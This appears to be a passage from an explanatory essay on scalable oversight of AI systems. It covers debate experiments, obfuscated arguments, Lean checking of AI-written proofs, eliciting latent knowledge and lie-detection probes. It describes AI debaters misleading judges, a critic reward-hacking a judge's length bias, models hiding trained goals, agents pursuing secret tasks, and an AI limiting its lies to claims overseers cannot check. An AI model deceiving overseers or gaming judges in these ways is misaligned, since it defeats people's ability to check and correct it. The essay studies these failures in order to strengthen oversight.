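When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. Parrish and colleagues had also found in 2022 that debates didn't help people answer questions from the same collection. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judges in the 2022 study could read the story briefly, so they depended less on the debaters than judges who couldn't read it at all. Their debates were also shorter.

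The judges' mistakes often depended on which passages they had seen. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had missed an argument or evidence that he could have used. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge. Khan and colleagues found that when their human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotations.

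### Quotations or arguments?

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4-Turbo in every role, letting the experts use verified quotations only, arguments only, or both. The judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with both, because an expert defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, so letting the debaters write freely helped the liar more than the honest debater.

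This is the alternative systems objection again. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, the liar could "simply create an alternative narrative in which their answer is correct". A judge who has not read the story couldn't tell which narrative was true.

But quotations alone don't explain the gain from debate, because the consultants could use them too. Consulting one expert raised the AI judge's accuracy by 6 points, from 48% to 54%, and debate raised it by another 22. For human judges, consultancy added 18 points and debate another 10. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that would expose him, but an opponent in a debate has a reason to find it. Most of the gain on this task therefore seems to come from checkable quotations chosen by people or AIs with opposite interests. The arguments around the quotations added little, and they made the AI judge less accurate.

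Khan and colleagues also found that the judge became more accurate when they made the debaters more persuasive, which seems to count in favour of argument. They increased persuasiveness by generating up to 32 versions of each speech and keeping the one that another AI found most convincing. The same method made consultants more misleading. However, the more persuasive debaters also used more genuine quotations, so the improvement may have come from better evidence.

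### When the judge can see everything that the debaters see

A debater can easily help a judge who hasn't read a story by showing him the right passage. But an overseer of a superhuman AI may have all the documents and still be unable to work out the answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations on nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and could quote verified passages from it. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the debaters and the judge had the same material, and most of the judges were weaker AIs than the debaters.

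When an article was hidden from the judges, they did better after a debate than when answering alone, though not as well as judges who could read the article. When nothing was hidden, weaker judges did little or no better after a debate than alone. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, but Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

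Newer models have done better on some tasks with nothing hidden. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one AI solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees with the answer and why. A weaker AI then judges whether the answer is correct. The table compares this with letting the first AI defend its answer unopposed, and gives the gains in points on a 100-point score that weights correct and incorrect answers equally.

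| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4, not significant | 31% |
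| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2, not significant | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. A critic might name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge could work through the program with that input. The judge can check such a claim without an outside record, as it can with the two prime factors of 8,633. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge checked the answer for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts when the first AI argued alone. When a critic was added, the judge mostly stopped checking and summarised the critic's opinion instead.

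Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference compared with a single criticism. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models, so they treat their explanation as a hypothesis, and they have not tested it on questions where nobody can verify the answer.

### Debates about claims that the judge has no easy way to test

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known technologies, such as past supersonic aircraft. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from. The researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. These judges picked the true claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Other judges heard only one AI and went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

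The percentages for debate correspond to 38 of 92 people being right beforehand and 53 afterwards, so the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be from 47% to 68%. The debates seem to have moved people away from false beliefs, but may have left them little more accurate than chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports a modest gain of 6.9 points in people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 after a debate, and a drop of 1.3 points after consultancy.

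Carro and colleagues found no consistent gain for AI judges. After the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, switched from many correct answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues then had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6%. They suggest that this result could challenge the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though the judges with false beliefs may have held them more firmly. In panels that mixed models, the minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

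### Training AIs to win debates

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train AIs, and training gives the debaters time to learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems and used a weaker Gemini model to judge its solutions. They recorded the correct answers but didn't use them for training.

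Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The steadier accuracy may matter more than the higher peak, because an overseer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

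The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

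### Arguments whose error nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob wins because he can always tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often stop an opponent from finding the error by making an **obfuscated argument**, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They ran debates with people as both debaters and judges, and fixed several problems with the rules, but couldn't fix this one.

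Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It is really the product of two large primes that neither she nor Bob knows. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into 1,000 equal ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which.

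If he picks a range at random, he will be right about one time in 1,000, and if Alice then divides that range again, his chances shrink further. At the end of the debate the judge will almost certainly divide the big number by a number that really isn't a factor, so the fact he checks will agree with the liar. The random checks that worked on an agent's report would fail here too, because only one claim is false among far more than anyone could check.

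Bob could win this debate by explaining his quick test. But there might be no quick test for a long false argument about a dam, and Alice may not know where the error is either, in which case questioning her wouldn't reveal it.

Debaters can't avoid the problem by showing the judge everything. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may be able to do a short calculation whose human-readable version would be too long even for the AI to write out. A practical debate therefore has to follow one path through the argument, and the honest debater has to know which path leads to the error. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this as a problem of unequal effort, because a liar can use a strategy that takes little computation but forces the honest opponent to do a much harder calculation.

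In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed **prover-estimator debate**, in which the honest debater doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

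In the example with 1,000 ranges, Bob can say that each of Alice's claims is 99.9% likely to be true. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so Alice hasn't established that the number is prime. She can object that one of the estimates is too low, and she will be right 999 times in 1,000. But if the amount she wins or loses depends on the size of Bob's error, she will win 0.001 each time she is right and lose 0.999 the one time she is wrong, for an average of zero. She could do better only if she could tell the true claims from the false one, and then Bob, with similar computing power, could learn to do the same.

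Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honesty wins only if the arguments are stable, which means roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. Otherwise an honest prover can lose. Suppose Alice correctly claims that all 100 joints of a dam will hold for two hundred years, and treats the joints as independent. If Bob says each joint is 99% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is only 37%. If he says 99.9%, the chance is 90%. Alice would have to convince the judge that Bob's estimate for each joint is too low by less than one percentage point, and the judge has no measurement that could show such a small difference.

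## What can overseers do about claims that no one can check?

The judge in the debate about the dam couldn't reach a decision because no measurement could distinguish a joint with a 99% chance of holding from one with a 99.9% chance. But an AI's report on a dam would contain hundreds of other claims, and people could test many of them. The engineer can start by sorting these claims by when they can be tested and what each test requires.

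| When someone can test it | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Now, by computation | Water will push on a wall 100 metres high and 200 metres wide with a force of 9.8 billion newtons | Work it out from the density of water |
| Now, by experiment | The new concrete reaches a certain strength in 28 days | Cast some cylinders and crush them |
| Later, by events | Joint 37 will leak within fifteen years | Wait |
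| Only by another AI | A 1,000-page argument, which no engineer can follow, shows that the design has no weak point | Ask a second AI to look for errors |
| Never | The older design would have collapsed by 2060 if the city had chosen it | None |

The city will have paid for the dam by the time joint 37 leaks. A second AI may share the first one's mistakes. Nobody will find out what would have happened to the rejected dam, because nobody will build it. The advice to build may depend on all five claims, so the engineer can't treat it as tested just because he has crushed some concrete.

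Claims that people can't fully check can become checkable. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. *Limits of Truth* (Pesce, 2026) reports that twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a team then rewrote it so that a computer could check every step, and it passed in 2014.

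The engineer can sometimes replace a claim he can't check with one he can. He can't wait two hundred years to see whether the dam stands, but he can ask the AI how far each joint will open in the first year and install gauges to measure it. The gauges may show within months that the AI has misunderstood the concrete, but they may not expose a lie, because the AI can give the true figure for the first year and a false one for the two-hundredth.

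### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased AI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Many come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

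Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a much smaller set. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model wrote a Lean proof for all ten results. Only about 42% of the main results in the October set had one.

Within 24 hours of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others and said its own audit had found the problems. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which draws on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

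One error can affect many other results in a collection like this. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe a 62-page paper that claims to settle a famous question about which equations have solutions in fractions. The paper depends on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either result when Leech and coauthors wrote. They also note that repairs like the 14 revisions are normal in frontier mathematics.

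By late November mathematicians had read only part of the release. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the proofs that had no Lean version, which were the majority. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that some researchers found nonsensical explanations and previously published results, and that checking everything could take years.

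In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a colleague couldn't understand the AI-written paper on one of his favourite problems. The mathematician also asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and it called at least one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow the paper has no good way to tell which AI is right unless someone produces a proof that a computer can check.

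### What a Lean proof certifies

A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, and the writer has added no axioms and left no gaps, then the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. The kernel runs the same check whether a student or a superhuman AI wrote the proof, and persuasive writing doesn't affect the result.

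People must still check that the formal statement means the same thing as the prose claim. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Suppose an AI claims to have disproved it, and supplies a Lean proof that some whole numbers satisfy the equation for n = 3. Lean's whole numbers start at 0, so the proof could be 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean's kernel would accept this, and only a reader who noticed that the formal statement left out "positive" would see that the proof doesn't disprove the theorem.

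Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming a match is easier for some results than for others. The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians have long suspected that all the important zeros have real part 1/2, and the new paper claims that none has a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. An expert can read those nine lines and let the computer check the proof, as one outsider has already done.

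A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the original expression gives 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the bad proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

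Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's claimed proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time. At one point, the paper limits the size of certain derivatives using four more derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. They think this happens because the AI keeps revising until Lean's kernel accepts something, and a revision that replaces a wrong step without saying so counts as a success.

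They don't claim OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. An overseer can therefore rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, but has to check any intermediate result from the paper separately before using it.

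Sometimes the formal statement and the prose agree, but neither answers the original question. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, and described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. A committee of physicists examined the proof before releasing it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical post on a Columbia University mathematics site, describes their assessment as mainly a check that the Lean version agreed with the claims in prose. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, on the same site, objects that the model had proved only "weak existence". Roughly, this means that a series of approximations to the theory has a limit, which may lack the properties physicists need. Under the official description of the prize problem, weak existence alone doesn't count.

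Pesce calls the ability to judge whether a statement was worth proving "discernment". He argues that mechanical checking works however capable the AI is, but discernment eventually fails because people can no longer read the statements they are approving. The engineer would meet this problem early, because Lean has no axioms about concrete. A Lean proof could show only that the dam will stand if the concrete, the rock and the earthquakes behave as the AI assumes. The engineer would have to understand those assumptions and test them in a laboratory or on the site.

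### Trusting a source because it passed the tests

Most of what an overseer wants to know won't come with a proof. The usual answer is to test the source on questions people can check, then trust it on the others.

Pesce retells a story about this from Herodotus. Around 550 BC Croesus, the king of Lydia, sent messengers to seven oracles to ask, on the hundredth day, what he was doing at that moment. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron, and the oracle at Delphi said so. Croesus then asked Delphi whether he should attack Persia, and was told that if he crossed the river Halys he would destroy a great empire. He crossed it and destroyed his own. His test was a good one, but it covered only answers that he could check against what he already knew.

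In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a modern version in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. An AI guards a diamond in a vault whose sensors and machinery are too complicated for a person to operate. It predicts what the cameras will show after any series of actions, and chooses actions that lead to video a person would approve of. The video looks the same whether those actions end with the diamond safe or with a thief having taken it and left a screen in front of the camera with a picture of it.

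To predict the video, the AI may have had to work out what happened to the diamond. This is latent knowledge, information inside the AI that its ordinary output doesn't reveal. The overseers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases where people know the answer.

Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. One translates what the AI knows into words. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that.

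| What happened | Honest reporter | Reporter that copies human beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera works | Still there | Still there |
| A thief took it in full view of the camera | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took it and left a screen in front of the camera | Gone | Still there |

If an overseer initially thinks the two reporters are equally likely, a thousand correct answers about thefts in full view won't change the odds, because both reporters would give those answers. Training may even favour the wrong one. Suppose the trainers were fooled in 10 of 10,000 cases and labelled a stolen diamond as present. The honest reporter will then appear to make ten mistakes and the other none.

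### Why a penalty for contradictions doesn't separate them

One proposed remedy is to penalise a reporter for contradicting itself. The honest reporter takes all its answers from one picture of the vault, so those answers should be consistent. A reporter that copies human beliefs will also copy the inconsistencies in them. The trainers could ask whether the diamond is there, whether anyone opened the door and what a second camera would show, and lower the score if the answers can't all be true.

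The penalty fails if the fake is good enough. A person who sees the picture of the diamond will believe that the diamond is there, that nobody opened the door and that a second camera would show it too. Those beliefs describe an ordinary quiet night, and they fit together as well as Marta's Wednesday evening did. If people's beliefs conflict in other cases, the penalty will teach the reporter to copy a more careful person, but the screen would fool that person too.

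The penalty can also fall on an honest reporter. If a thief cut the diamond in two and left one half, the reporter might say both that the diamond is still there and that somebody has stolen it. Neither answer is dishonest. They conflict because the words don't fit the situation well.

Christiano and his colleagues also considered favouring the reporter that does less computation, since working out what a person would think seems like extra work. But the AI may represent the vault very differently from how people do, and translating that representation may take more work than predicting what a person would believe.

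The overseers could install a second camera instead of asking the AI what one would show. The thief would then need two screens. But if the AI knows about the new camera, it can take that camera into account when choosing its actions, so the overseers gain most from an instrument the AI doesn't know about.

### Easy labels and hard questions

Experiments are needed to show whether training favours the honest reporter in practice. Researchers usually train a model or a probe on easy questions, which people can label, and test it on harder ones.

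Early results were encouraging. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Alex Mallen and colleagues designed a test closer to the vault case. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text, then used probes to look for the correct answers in the models' activations. On questions harder than those used to train it, their best probe recovered about 75% of the accuracy lost when Bob appeared.

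In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried the same approach on lies. They trained simple probes on easy cases, such as a model told to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on more realistic ones, such as a model hiding insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still didn't think the method was good enough to be a robust defence.

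The 2026 study by Canavan and colleagues found that methods using no correct answers failed on untidy data. It also tested methods that learn from easy questions, and these were unreliable too when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth. In the vault, what a person would believe might be such a feature.

All of these experiments are limited to questions that somebody could check, because the researchers needed the answers to score them. The questions were hard only for the model or for an imaginary overseer. Good results show that training on arithmetic for ten-year-olds may help with university mathematics, but they are weaker evidence about the stolen diamond, because the honest reporter and its rival give the same answers wherever anyone can check.

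### Reading what an AI believes

A probe could be useful even if it can't find the truth, as long as it can tell when an AI says something that the AI itself takes to be false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call such a statement a **knowing falsehood**. To label one, they need some way to establish what a model believes, and they accept any of three kinds of evidence:

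1. The text that the model has just read clearly states the fact. For example, a tool has reported that two tests failed.
2. The model gives one answer under pressure and another when the researchers remove the pressure.
3. The model must have learned the fact in training, because it could not have done well in training otherwise.

They trained their probes mostly on the first kind, since anyone can label those cases by reading the text. Their collection contains 163,016 conversations, half of which include a knowing falsehood. In a typical conversation, the model answers a question and the user asks, "Did you answer accurately?" If the first answer was false and the model replies "Yes", the reply is a lie too.

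To test a new conversation, the researchers add a similar question at the end and fill in the model's reply, first as "Yes" and then as "No". The probe scores the activations for both replies, and the difference between the scores shows which reply looks more like a lie.

The researchers then tried the probes on AI agents that used computer tools, after telling some of the agents to carry out a secret task alongside the user's. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen step towards the secret task gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would score 50%. The best probes reached 98.7% on one set of tasks, compared with 97.7% for the best AI monitor that read only the agents' actions. The probes also need far less computing power to run.

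The hardest test used lies that nobody could detect from the text. Two models denied having a certain hidden goal, but one had been trained to have it, so only its denial was false. With the models' reasoning removed, the two conversations had the same structure, but the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

This result is evidence that training on checkable lies can help with uncheckable ones. Other probes failed the same kind of test in a 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues, so success seems to depend on the probe and its training data. An overseer with only a weaker probe, and no models in which he had planted goals himself, would not have known that the probe was missing lies.

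Where lies are rare, even the better probe would mostly flag honest denials, the same trouble the insurer's interviewers had. With 100 lies among 100,000 denials, only about one flag in 33 would be right.

The probes are also meant to detect lies, which is a narrower job than finding the truth. If the AI believes that the concrete is 50% stronger than it is, it isn't lying, and a perfect probe wouldn't flag its answer. If it believes that joint 37 will fail first but names joint 12, the probe should flag the answer even if joint 12 does fail first. True but misleading statements don't count as lies, so a probe wouldn't have flagged the Delphic prophecy about a great empire.

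The engineer may have none of the three kinds of evidence for his question. The conversation contains no information about how long the dam will last, and nobody trained the AI to believe a particular figure. He can ask again without pressuring the AI to give a welcome answer, but that helps only if the AI lies because of that pressure. He would be relying on a probe that has been shown to work only in cases where somebody else knew what the AI believed.

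### Can a liar stay where nobody can look?

An AI that understands its overseers well could limit the false claims in its report to those they can't test. Random checks don't help with claims when there is no record to check them against, and a debate doesn't help if neither side can show the judge the error. Training that corrects only the claims people test can have the same effect, even if the AI doesn't plan it.

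But the liar can't use just any false claim. If it overstates the strength of the concrete, somebody will crush a test cylinder and find out. It needs a false claim that matters to the decision but has little connection to anything the engineer can measure. For example, it could pass off a 99% joint as a 99.9% joint, a difference that could determine whether the dam is safe. A pessimist can argue that important decisions often depend on small differences like this.

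A more hopeful argument is that a liar can't know which claims will become checkable. Facts are connected in ways a liar may not foresee, and new tools reveal more of those connections. A false step in the proof Hales submitted in 1998 might have seemed safe from the referees, but a computer would have caught it sixteen years later. An AI that hid a false lemma in one of OpenAI's manuscripts today would also risk being caught, probably much sooner, because other AIs can now write Lean proofs.

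Suppose an AI tells forty lies that nobody can check today, and each has a 2% chance of becoming checkable within ten years. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one becomes checkable is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If it tells only one lie, the probability is 2%. This risk may deter an AI from lying routinely, but it does much less to deter one that lies only once, about the decision that matters most.

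The argument also works only if exposure in ten years would harm the liar. An AI that gets what it wants next month may have no reason to care. An AI that is superhuman in a field may also be better than its overseers at predicting which claims people will learn to test.

Overseers can raise the risk that a lie is caught later by keeping the AI's answers, including those nobody can test yet, and rechecking them when a new method appears. The engineer could write down how far each joint is predicted to open in each decade. Pesce also thinks that this record is the only tool that still works when people can't judge an answer as it arrives. Overseers may learn from it how far to trust the AI's successors, though too late to help with the first dam.

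### Acting without a test

The cautious rule is for overseers to take no action that depends on a claim no one can check. Pesce doesn't propose this rule, but he gives a reason for it. People who can't judge an answer can't tell a profound truth from confident nonsense. The rule also leaves a liar with little to gain, since nobody acts on the false claim.

Overseers can refuse to rely on a claim that no one can check, but how much harm this does depends on what they would do instead. A mathematician can leave an unformalised proof alone until somebody checks it, and lose only time. A doctor whose patient is dying can't wait for certainty, and refusing the AI's suggestion is also a decision about treatment. People already act on expert advice that they can't check, but they often know that other experts could check it and that bad advice may end the adviser's career.

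The engineer can at least work out how much trust the decision requires. Suppose the AI's design would save £100 million compared with a standard dam, and a collapse would cost £20 billion. The saving outweighs the added risk only if the new design raises the chance of collapse by less than 0.5 percentage points, because 0.5% of £20 billion is £100 million.

He could also reduce the damage a mistake would do. If he filled the reservoir in stages and watched the gauges, he might discover nine in ten weak dams early, and drain and repair each for £1 billion. A weak dam would then cost an average of £2.9 billion (0.9 × £1 billion + 0.1 × £20 billion), and he could accept an extra risk of about 3.4%. But filling the reservoir slowly would not reveal a weakness that takes 150 years to appear. For that kind of weakness the limit stays at 0.5%, and if he has only the AI's word that the risk is lower,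 he should build the standard dam.
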